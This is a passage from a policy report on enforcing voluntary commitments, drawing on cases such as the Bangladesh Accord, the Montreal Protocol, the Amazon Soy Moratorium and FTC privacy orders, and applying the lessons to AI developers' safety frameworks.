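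Berliner and Prakash conclude that members gained goodwill from their association with the UN without making expensive changes. Their statistical controls cannot remove every selection effect, and firms with bad records may have joined because they needed the goodwill. The ratings they used also depend partly on what companies disclose and what critics notice, and large, famous firms attract more critics. Even so, a decade of data gives no sign that compulsory reporting, backed by expulsion, improved the conduct being reported. A penalty seems to affect the behaviour it is attached to, and the Compact penalised members for failing to report.

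### Sugar in food and sugar in drinks

England is a rare case of a government using a voluntary target and a financial penalty for similar purposes at the same time. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contributed most to children's sugar intake, including biscuits, breakfast cereals, yogurts and chocolate. It published progress reports but set no penalty for missing the target.

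In the same year it announced a levy on soft drinks, which took effect across the United Kingdom in April 2018. Manufacturers initially paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams. A company selling 100 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams would owe £24 million annually, but would owe nothing if it cut the sugar to just below 5 grams.

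The government's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities published the results in *Sugar reduction: industry progress 2015 to 2020* (2022).

| | Foods in the voluntary programme | Soft drinks under the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Public target of 20%, with progress reports | Tax that rises with sugar content |
| Change in average sugar content, 2015 to 2020 | −3.5% | −46% |

The averages give more weight to products that sell more, and the food figure covers supermarkets' and manufacturers' own brands. Much of the levy's effect came from its announcement rather than from companies paying it, because many drinks companies changed their recipes before April 2018.

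The contrast overstates what the tax alone achieved. A drinks company can replace sugar with a sweetener and change little except the taste. In chocolate or a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk and texture, so a manufacturer that removes it has to add something else. Drinks companies had also begun to reduce sugar before 2016, as customers moved to diet brands. The government did not assign foods and drinks to the two policies at random, and it may have taxed drinks because it expected them to be easier to change.

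Sugar reductions within the voluntary programme depended heavily on the product. Breakfast cereals and yogurts lost more than a tenth of their sugar and chocolate lost hardly any, although cereal and yogurt makers faced no greater penalty than chocolate makers. The sugar in packaged milk drinks fell by more than a fifth. These drinks were exempt from the levy, but the Treasury had said it would review the exemption in light of the industry's progress. Their makers therefore faced a specific threat, with a date and a known tax rate, of the kind that Segerson and Miceli's theory requires. Milk drinks are also easier to reformulate than biscuits, so the threat may explain only part of the difference.

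Even with these allowances, the gap between 3.5% and 46% is too large for chemistry alone to explain. The food industry missed its target by a wide margin and the government did not then tax biscuits, so a company that doubted the threat in 2016 was right.

### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

The food companies at least had a target that the government monitored, but many companies set their own targets and deadlines for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A safety framework is also a promise that a company sets for itself. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) examined what happened when such emissions targets came due. It identified 1,041 companies around the world with a target that ended in 2020.

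| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it, with no outcome disclosed | 320 | 31% |

Among companies whose results are known, 88% met their targets. If all the companies that did not report their results had failed, the overall success rate would be 61%. Companies presumably had more reason to withhold bad results, so the true rate is probably closer to 61%. Meeting a target also does not show that the promise changed anything. Companies chose targets they expected to reach, and emissions in 2020 were unusually low because of the pandemic.

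Jiang, Kim and Lu found that the press had reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. They found no significant change in these companies' share prices, the tone of their news coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. When the same companies had announced their targets years earlier, their coverage and ratings had improved.

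A company could therefore be rewarded for making a promise and lose nothing by breaking it. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that reputation alone will enforce AI commitments. It does not contradict Johnson's study of OSHA's press releases, because those releases publicised violations that OSHA had already established. No government agency did this for emissions targets, so a journalist reporting a missed target would have had to find a promise from perhaps ten years earlier, look up the result and explain why it mattered.

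Leading AI developers get far more attention than the average company with an emissions target, so a missed promise by OpenAI is more likely to make the news. The more worrying finding for AI is the third of cases in which companies stopped mentioning their targets. When a company stops mentioning a commitment, there is no event to report, and outsiders will notice only if they keep a list of what the company promised and when each promise falls due.

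### Regulators' attention, goals and checks

Few voluntary programmes have done much better. Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, summarised case studies of programmes including 33/50 and reported that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking". It advised governments against relying on voluntary programmes for major changes in behaviour. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides also found disappointing results when they combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall blames weak goals, which companies outside a programme sometimes exceeded, and members that took the credit without keeping to the goals at all.

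The effects of some programmes also changed over time. According to Griffiths and colleagues, members of an EPA climate programme called Climate Wise improved at first, but their advantage disappeared within one or two years. Metal-finishing firms in another EPA programme, Strategic Goals, had no advantage at first but gained some in later years. The threat of regulation helped explain the reductions by both members and non-members of that programme. Companies that registered their greenhouse gas reductions with the US Department of Energy increased their emissions while others reduced theirs.

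Several of the programmes with better results had attention from a regulator. Griffiths and colleagues themselves studied the Tox-Minus Initiative in Ohio, which resembles the AI commitments in several ways. In 2007, embarrassed by its rank among the most polluted states, Ohio invited its 100 largest emitters to join. Each member chose its own five-year goal, which the state published, and had to report progress annually and tell the state if it revised the goal. Forty-four of the invited plants joined, along with nine others. All 53 filed the first progress report, but only 42 filed the second.

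Plants that received an invitation significantly reduced their air emissions, whether or not they joined. The regulator's letter telling a plant that it was among the hundred worst may have mattered more than the pledge. Members cut more than non-members mainly in emissions that the Clean Air Act already regulated. Part of the overall fall could have happened anyway, because some plants make a list of the worst after an unusually bad year and then return to normal. Ohio had tried to limit this effect by ignoring one-time releases when it drew up the list.

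In the Tuck School of Business article, King lists the features he sees in effective programmes. A government or campaigners outside the industry can put pressure on members. An impartial body evaluates compliance, often with third-party checks, and members have a forum for revising the rules. Most of the evidence here fits the first feature, outside pressure. The case for third-party checks is weaker, since certification had no measurable effect in Responsible Care. Checks may work only when they measure results and someone acts on the findings, as in Gujarat, but no study of a voluntary programme has varied those two things separately.

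Voluntary programmes tend to have larger effects when they target a specific outcome that outsiders can measure and when a regulator can impose something worse. This pattern is loose, because it rests on perhaps a dozen programmes, almost all about pollution. Most had no penalty for poor performance, which leaves few programmes with penalties for comparison. The fall in chemical accidents is a clear exception to the pattern, because it came without outside checks or sanctions.

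Treaties provide a larger set of cases. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in fields from human rights to shipping. Most of the treaties had not achieved their aims, except in trade and finance, where they consistently worked. The researchers also compared design features of treaties, such as arrangements for transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement. Only enforcement provisions had the potential to make treaties more effective in the fields where they usually fail.

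This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's side of the older debate about compliance, but the selection effect applies to treaties as well as to companies. States may agree to enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, or in areas like trade, where each party can easily retaliate against a cheat. Enforcement clauses would then appear mainly in treaties that would have worked without them. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mostly through social pressure and changing norms, and less through long legal processes. The two findings are compatible if governments take a norm more seriously when they could be penalised for breaking it, though the synthesis does not test that explanation.

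## Case histories of regimes with inspection and escalating penalties

Case histories can show how checks and penalties work together in practice, which averages across many treaties and programmes cannot. This section covers four well-documented regimes: peer inspection in the US nuclear industry, the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the Amazon Soy Moratorium. In each, someone other than the party making the promise could check at least part of that party's conduct, and a party that persistently broke its promise could suffer a serious loss.

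These cases are well known largely because they seemed to work, so they cannot show how often such regimes fail. Responsible Care began much as the nuclear scheme did, after one company's accident frightened a whole industry, but it did not reduce pollution.

### Peer inspection in the US nuclear industry

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station convinced American utilities that one company's mistakes could end nuclear power for all of them. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, watch operators at work, examine the plant and interview managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps its reports and ratings confidential. This makes it easier for staff to speak openly, but the public cannot tell how well a plant is doing or whether INPO is too lenient.

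INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Its penalties depend on people whose opinion matters to a chief executive. Joseph Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes private meetings at which the heads of all the utilities learned which plants had the worst ratings. The industry's insurer also sees the reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that stands behind INPO, can fine a company and close its plant.

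INPO's dealings with one operator became public in 1988, when the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania (Austin, 1988). Pate listed three years of warnings, which the table shows alongside the NRC's actions.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives | |
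| December 1985 to January 1986 | Inspects early, rates the plant 5 and writes to the chief executive about managers' defensiveness | |
| June 1986 | | Fines the company $200,000 |
| October to November 1986 | Inspects early again and raises the rating to 4 | Chairman privately expresses concern to the chief executive |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Rates the plant 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant |
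| January 1988 | Asks the company to send Pate's letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC | |
| By September 1988 | | Imposes its largest fine ever on a utility |

The NRC imposed the 1986 fine for repeated operator errors, which it blamed on inattention and complacency. Neither that fine nor INPO's private warnings solved the problem. The NRC closed the plant after engineers from General Electric, whom the utility had hired to improve conduct in the control room, reported that operators had been sleeping on duty. The engineers had first complained to the utility's managers without success. INPO's inspectors had visited five months before the shutdown and raised the plant's rating.

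INPO was more effective afterwards. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that management had not fundamentally changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. In December he asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation. Managers had just refused a similar request, and they agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In one interview in the records, a witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

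Pate's letter of January 1988 blamed the company's senior management as well as the operators. His request to send it to the insurer had some force, because the insurer had already made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Later that year the NRC (1988) defended its decision to fine both the company and some of its employees.

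INPO may have contributed little to this outcome. The company was already losing money on a closed plant and looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business, and Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues". But INPO had identified weak support from headquarters in its 1984 inspection, and Pate noted in January 1988 that nobody there had yet been held responsible. The resignation came three weeks later, which is weak evidence that the letter mattered.

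The same doubt applies to the whole industry. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start, but the NRC's stricter rules after Three Mile Island and the higher earnings from running without interruption may also explain the drop. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Peach Bottom does show that peer pressure can fail for years when managers won't listen, even with expert inspectors inside the plant.

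### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, unions and clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that 217 brands eventually joined. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, one of the groups that helped create it, the brands had to make their suppliers carry out essential repairs, help pay for them where necessary, and stop buying from factories that missed their deadlines.

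The Accord enforced brands' promises separately from factories' duties. If a brand broke its promise, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. Two global union federations brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

Independent engineers inspected the factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards. The Accord published their reports and each factory's repair plan, so workers, buyers and journalists could see which repairs were late. A factory that fell behind received a notice and then a warning. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* explains that the factory returned to an earlier stage if it made real progress. If it did not, every Accord brand had to stop buying from it. Just Style's *Looming Accord closure a risk to Bangladesh sourcing*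 compares this to being blacklisted by more than 200 customers at once.

The penalties depended on how serious the breach was. Slow repairs led to warnings. According to the International Accord, a supplier loses its buyers immediately if inspectors verify fraud. It can also lose them, after warnings, if a factory refuses to evacuate a dangerous building or to resolve workers' safety complaints.

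The Accord used every step. An official of the manufacturers' association told RMG Bangladesh that about 100 factories had reached the second stage because their repairs were too slow. After five years of monitoring, the Accord cut off another 20 factories in one August, Apparel Resources reported. It also told the brands to stop buying from any other factory with the same owner. Without that rule, an owner could have let one factory fail and moved its orders to another.

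By late 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. It is hard to say how much of this was due to binding arbitration, because a rival programme without it reported similar results. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, had set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But the companies controlled it, and unions had no right to take a member to arbitration. By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

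The two programmes were not independent, however. Many factories supplied brands in both, so the Alliance benefited from repairs that the Accord also demanded, and the Alliance's members knew that critics would compare them with the Accord. Still, the Alliance's record suggests that the threat of losing buyers did more than the threat of arbitration to get buildings repaired. Arbitration may have mattered more for keeping brands from quietly giving up when the public lost interest.

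After Rana Plaza, progress on repairs was much slower at the Bangladeshi factories left to the government's own inspection programme, most of which did not supply Accord or Alliance brands. This suggests that international attention after the disaster was not the only reason factories made repairs, and that pressure from buyers also mattered. But many of the government-inspected factories were smaller and had less money, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of that pressure.

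The Accord's power came from its buyers, but it could use that power only while the Bangladeshi state allowed it to operate. In 2018 a court ordered the Accord to leave the country by 30 November. The Accord replied that factories behind on their repairs would then become ineligible to supply its brands, according to The Financial Express' *Around 500 RMG factories may lose business due to Accord's departure*. The threat was limited because H&M, one of the largest buyers, announced that it would not leave Bangladesh if the Accord had to close, as The Daily Star's *Bangladesh clothing factories face squeeze if safety push blocked* reported.

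In 2020 the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to the RMG Sustainability Council, which brands, unions and factory owners govern together. A procedure issued by the council (RMG Sustainability Council, 2022) kept the staged warnings before a supplier loses the brands' business. Factory owners now help run the system that can penalize them, which may weaken it, but without their agreement the inspections might have ended altogether. The owners also had a legitimate grievance because, as Just Style notes, the brands contributed far too little to the cost of meeting their own demands.

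### The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Every government reports each year how much of each chemical its country produced, imported and exported. The treaty's secretariat compares the figures with the agreed limits. A committee of ten governments then examines any apparent breach and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all the parties.

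A case can start when another government complains, the secretariat raises a query, or a government reports itself. The committee can collect information inside a country only if that country invites it. The parties can respond to a breach with help, a formal caution or the suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals. They usually begin by agreeing a plan with yearly targets. A fund paid for mainly by richer countries has spent several billion dollars helping developing countries replace the chemicals.

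Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 its government admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties limited which countries Russia could export the chemicals to and made foreign aid depend on its progress, but did not go as far as a general suspension of its rights. Donors then paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late.

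The treaty as a whole has been a success, with production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals down by about 99%. But how much of this the treaty caused is debatable. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that governments cut CFCs in the late 1980s further than the treaty required, and that self-interest could explain the cuts. Substitutes were becoming available, and rich countries feared skin cancer. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow treaties.

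The objection is weaker for later cuts in poorer countries, many of which relied on the fund to pay for new equipment. The treaty also banned its members from trading the chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The fund and the trade ban gave governments reasons to comply before any case began, and may have contributed more than the non-compliance procedure.

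The procedure could also miss production that governments didn't report. CFC-11 production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010, and governments' reports gave no sign of a problem. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and other institutions reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions since 2012 had been about 25% higher than in the previous decade, and the measurements pointed to new production somewhere in East Asia.

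Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, although the parties never formally found China in breach.

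This episode can look like a failure of the regime, because self-reporting missed illegal production for about five years, or like a success, because the problem ended quickly and without a formal penalty once outsiders had published their evidence. The Chinese government presumably didn't want the production to continue, since it had accepted money to end it. The measurements worked because the gas has almost no natural source and lasts for decades, so the operators of a secret factory cannot keep its emissions from reaching other people's instruments.

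### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace linked Amazon soy to deforestation, and major customers threatened to stop buying it. The traders that bought about 90% of the region's soy responded by promising not to buy any grown on newly cleared land. They later set the cutoff date at July 2008. The pact went further than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land.

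A working group of traders and environmental organisations ran the checks, which covered 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Satellites first identified clearings larger than 25 hectares. The group then looked for soy on that land and matched it to a farm, which the traders had to exclude. Farmers could still avoid detection by clearing smaller patches.

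The Amazon Soy Moratorium had a single penalty, which made land cleared after the cutoff ineligible for soy sales indefinitely (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*). Under Brazil's Forest Code, by contrast, a landowner who has cleared forest illegally can eventually correct the violation and farm the land lawfully. The traders' rule therefore permanently reduced the value of cleared land, which gave speculators less reason to clear it in the hope of a later amnesty. A single penalty departs from the enforcement pyramid, but escalating warnings would have made little sense for a forest that takes decades to grow back.

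Before the pact, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest directly. Afterwards almost none did, even though the total area of soy more than tripled. The promise was easier to keep because farmers could expand onto at least 9.7 million hectares cleared before the cutoff.

UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon* notes that Brazil's government was strengthening its rules against deforestation at the same time. A simple comparison of deforestation before and after 2006 would therefore credit the traders with any reduction caused by the government's rules. To separate the two effects, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) used a method called triple differences in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*.

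Suppose that after 2006 the deforestation rate falls by 2 percentage points on Amazon land suitable for soy and by 0.8 points on Amazon land unsuitable for it, a difference of 1.2 points. Suppose also that the same difference is 0.5 points in a neighbouring region where the government's rules applied but the moratorium did not. The estimated effect of the moratorium is then 1.2 minus 0.5, or 0.7 points.

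The moratorium reduced deforestation by an estimated 0.66 percentage points, give or take 0.32. That amounts to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved in its first ten years, with a range of 9,000 to 27,000. Rausch and colleagues put the reduction at 35% in the areas at risk from soy.

The main threat to this estimate is displacement. If farmers who could no longer clear forest in the Amazon cleared land in the neighbouring region instead, the comparison would count the damage there as a benefit of the moratorium. The 2020 analysis found no sign of this, but Rausch and colleagues accept later evidence that some deforestation may have shifted to the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest. They still consider the moratorium the most effective voluntary policy of its kind. Their work received funding from the Swiss branch of WWF, whose Brazilian branch belonged to the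 working group. The result also depends on method, since a comparison of land close to either side of the Amazon's border shows no statistically significant effect on deforestation for soy.

Even if the central estimate is right, the traders did not achieve that effect alone. Heilmayr and colleagues conclude that the moratorium relied on public property registries and public monitoring of deforestation. The traders' private penalty worked partly because the state had already paid for much of the evidence.

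### Competition law and penalties imposed by peers

The moratorium worked because nearly all the large buyers took part. If only one trader had refused soy from newly cleared land, farmers could have sold it to another. But competitors who agree not to buy from someone may break competition law, which is meant to stop companies from using their combined power against suppliers, customers or rivals.

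In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended the Amazon soy moratorium while it investigated the traders for acting like a cartel. It also suspected them of sharing commercially sensitive information, according to Mighty Earth's *Brazil Suspends Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The traders had ten days to comply or face substantial fines. At the end of September, CADE lifted the suspension until the end of the year to allow time for a settlement, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).

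Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets inside and outside the pact's reach to see whether traders had used it to push down prices. They found no systematic difference in what farmers received, which counts against the accusation of price-fixing. Other complaints remain, because the pact closed most of the market to crops from about 739,000 hectares of land that was suitable for soy and had been cleared legally after the cutoff.

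The competition case had not yet led the traders to leave the pact when a tax law took effect in January 2026. Under the law, the state of Mato Grosso, a major soy producer, withdrew tax breaks from companies whose environmental promises went beyond legal requirements. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* describes the change as a key factor in the traders' decision to leave that month. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) lists Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi among those that left. The traders' association, ABIOVE, said the agreement had "fulfilled its historic role". Individual companies could have stayed in and given up the tax breaks, but Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) found that by July the pact's website listed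 no signatories.

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered CADE to close its proceedings. Three judges disagreed and would have left the question to CADE (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). The court also upheld the states' power to deny tax breaks to companies that join such pacts. Flávio Dino, the judge who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that companies are free to choose whose soy they buy and that states are equally free to choose whom they subsidise (Macia 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com "ideia de equilíbrio"*).

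The ruling left the moratorium lawful but without members. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the pact will lead to the loss of 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years, with a margin of error of almost half that figure.

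AI companies that agreed to punish a fellow developer for breaking its safety framework would face similar legal risks. They might refuse to share research with the developer, or ask cloud providers not to serve it. Han and colleagues' model relies on this kind of penalty, but a competition authority could easily see it as an attempt by rivals to cripple a competitor.

A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are more favourable to joint standards on environmental and social matters, but companies should still be free to stay out and should not exchange sensitive information unnecessarily.

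These risks are smaller if competitors do not decide the penalty. An independent body could check compliance and publish its findings, and each customer, insurer and investor could then decide separately how to respond. This sanction is weaker, because a developer that loses one customer may find another. A government could solve that problem by authorising the scheme or imposing the penalty itself. INPO avoided most of the risks of competitors deciding penalties because American utilities in the 1980s were mainly regional monopolies, so a utility gained few customers when another one's reactor closed.

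### Conditions in frontier AI

The table compares the four regimes with the situation of the leading AI developers.

| Condition | Nuclear industry | Bangladesh Accord | Montreal Protocol | Soy Moratorium | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Dozens of utilities | About 200 brands, 1,600 factories | Few CFC makers at first | A few large traders | About a dozen with safety frameworks |
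| Shared reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Rana Plaza | Limited | Strong among exporters | Uncertain |
| Observable breaches | By inspectors inside the plant | By engineers | From the air, after a delay | By satellite | Mostly hidden inside companies |
| Powerful buyers | No, but an insurer | Yes | No, but trading partners | Yes, until they left | Some, with no joint scheme |
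| Regulator in reserve | Yes, able to close a plant | Weak | None above the governments | Yes, for illegal clearing | Partial |

The small number of developers is an advantage, since one inspection team could get to know them all. Breaches are much harder to observe. Outsiders can try to defeat a released model's safeguards, but this reveals little about models that a company uses only internally. For those, the nuclear industry is the closest precedent, because INPO's inspectors could enter the plant and Pate could demand internal records. Even there, the most serious misconduct came to light because engineers reported it.

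It is also unclear whether AI companies share a reputation the way utilities did. If an accident at one developer led governments to stop work at all of them, each would have a strong reason to watch the others. But if customers moved to a competitor, the competitor would gain from the accident. Utilities feared the first outcome after Three Mile Island, but AI companies have not yet had an accident that shows which to expect.

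Buyers could have a lot of influence over AI developers. Governments and large companies could require a developer to accept outside checks before signing a contract with it, much as the nuclear insurer required access to INPO's reports. But a buyer is less likely to carry out a threat to leave when it has no equally good alternative, and a customer that needs the most capable model has only a few suppliers. Clothing brands could move orders between thousands of factories, and even so H&M was unwilling to leave Bangladesh.

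The greatest difficulty in applying escalating penalties to AI may be how slowly they escalate. INPO reported declining standards at Peach Bottom in December 1984, and the NRC closed the plant 27 months later. A leading AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. If each increase in penalty required another yearly inspection, the developer could replace the model that caused the first warning long before it faced a serious penalty.

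## Legal records from privacy, drug trials and online platforms

A regulator with real powers backed the nuclear industry's inspectors, but most public promises have no such backing until a law provides it. American consumer law, the US duty to publish drug trial results and the EU's code on disinformation each gave legal force to conduct that was once voluntary. Their enforcement records show how often the authorities used their penalties and how companies reacted.

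### Broken promises as deception

No general American law requires a company to keep its public promises. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and since the late 1990s the FTC has applied that ban to companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under the FTC's test, as restated in FTC (2016), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is "material", meaning it would probably affect what they buy or do. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, according to FTC attorney Fair (2019).

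Suppose a messaging company promises to delete customers' messages after 30 days but keeps them for a year. The promise is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and it could easily influence the choice of a messaging service. If the company had promised only to "take privacy seriously", the FTC would struggle to show that the promise was false. The same law can apply to an AI company's safety promises, but a pledge to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to the promise to take privacy seriously than to the 30-day limit. A company could also argue that few customers choose a chatbot based on its developer's policy on biological weapons.

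A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting differently usually hasn't misled anyone about its future conduct. In one exception, from privacy law, the FTC objected in 2004 when a company applied a weaker privacy policy to data it had already collected under a stricter one. When an AI company weakens its safety framework, the public usually hasn't given it anything comparable in reliance on the old version.

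The FTC usually cannot impose a fine for a first breach, although some laws, such as the one on children's privacy, are exceptions. It can order the company to stop, and most companies settle by accepting an order that typically lasts twenty years. If the company breaks the order, a court can impose a penalty for each violation. This two-step process gives companies fair warning, because "deceptive" is a broad word and the order spells out what the company must not do.

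The arrangement resembles Harrington's scheme and has the same weakness, because a company with no order against it can break a promise once with little legal consequence.

### Facebook's order and the $5 billion penalty

Facebook received its order in 2012, after the FTC charged it with eight privacy violations. One charge was that Facebook passed users' information to outside apps that their friends used, even when users had chosen to share it only with friends. The order banned further misrepresentations and required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years.

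In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of these users hadn't taken the quiz but had a friend who did. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired to carry out the outside assessments, had given no warning, and in 2017 it reported that the company's privacy controls were working.

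In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order and to accept new restrictions and changes to its management (FTC, 2019). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also had to report on compliance every quarter. In return, the FTC dropped any claims that Facebook or its officers had violated the 2012 order, according to *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (Linebaugh, 2019).

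The five commissioners split three to two. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) argued for the majority that the settlement far exceeded what the agency could have expected to win in court years later. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the dissenters, doubted that the order or the money would deter Facebook and wanted the agency to sue. The Washington Examiner's *FTC slaps Facebook with $5B fine over privacy missteps* noted that the company had taken in $15 billion in the previous quarter, so the penalty equalled about one month's revenue.

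However, whether a penalty deters depends more on how it compares with the gain from the breach than on its share of revenue. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, three times the 3% of turnover in the EU's AI law. Law & Crime quotes the other dissenter, Rohit Chopra, as saying that the FTC's 2012 fine against Google was more than five times the company's unjust gains, and asking whether the same was true of Facebook's. Although Google's fine was only $22.5 million, it may have been harsher relative to the gain.

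*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) also argues that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business model, which makes money by tracking users for advertisers. If Chopra was right, the 2012 order banned certain conduct but left the company with the same reasons to engage in it. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had not fully complied with the new order either.

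The case shows that a company can face a large penalty for breaking a promise that an order has made binding. It also shows that the process can be slow, since the penalty came seven years after the order. The agency's investigation followed press reports rather than the assessments it had required.

### False claims of Safe Harbor membership

From 2000 to 2015, an American company could receive personal data from the EU by joining a programme called Safe Harbor. Member companies certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles, and many advertised their membership in their privacy policies.

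Some of these claims were false, and anyone could have found this out by comparing a company's website with the government's list of current members, but the FTC brought its first cases only in 2009. The European Commission was still complaining of a "persisting problem of false claims" shortly before the FTC stepped up enforcement, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor*. The privacy association IAPP's *FTC Settles Safe Harbor Charges Against 12 Companies* also says the new cases came after European criticism of weak enforcement.

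By June 2014 the FTC (2014) had final orders against 14 companies, including BitTorrent, American Apparel and the Denver Broncos football team. A typical case was Fantage, which ran online games for children. The law firm Gordon Rees reports that Fantage's certification lapsed from June 2012 until January 2014, while its website still claimed membership. Another 13 companies settled in 2015. Seven had let their certification lapse and six had allegedly never sought it, according to the National Law Review.

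None of these companies paid a fine for the false claim. The settlements banned further misrepresentations about such programmes, and a company that broke its settlement would face a penalty of $16,000 per violation, according to the legal site LexBlog. The cases did not establish how the companies had treated anyone's data, and the law firm Hunton notes that the FTC did not necessarily accuse them of violating the privacy principles themselves.

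The FTC was therefore enforcing only the membership label, much as the UN Global Compact enforced only the filing of a report.

### The duty to report drug trials

Researchers may publish drug trials that succeed and leave out those that fail, which gives doctors too favourable a picture of the treatment. A 2007 US law therefore requires the organisers of many trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017, and results from the first trials they covered were due a year later.

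The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty, has a series of steps that look much like an enforcement pyramid:

1. It sends a preliminary letter, called a pre-notice, and allows 30 days before reviewing the trial again.
2. If the results are still missing, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance.
3. It can then seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a case.
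4. If 30 days pass after the formal notice without a correction, it can seek up to another $10,000 for each further day.

The FDA states these amounts in its letters, but they rise with inflation. By 2026 the daily maximum was $15,107, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* (2026). At that rate, a further year of delay could cost about $5.5 million for a single trial. But the daily penalty starts only after a formal notice, so an organiser that never receives one owes no daily penalty, however late the results are.

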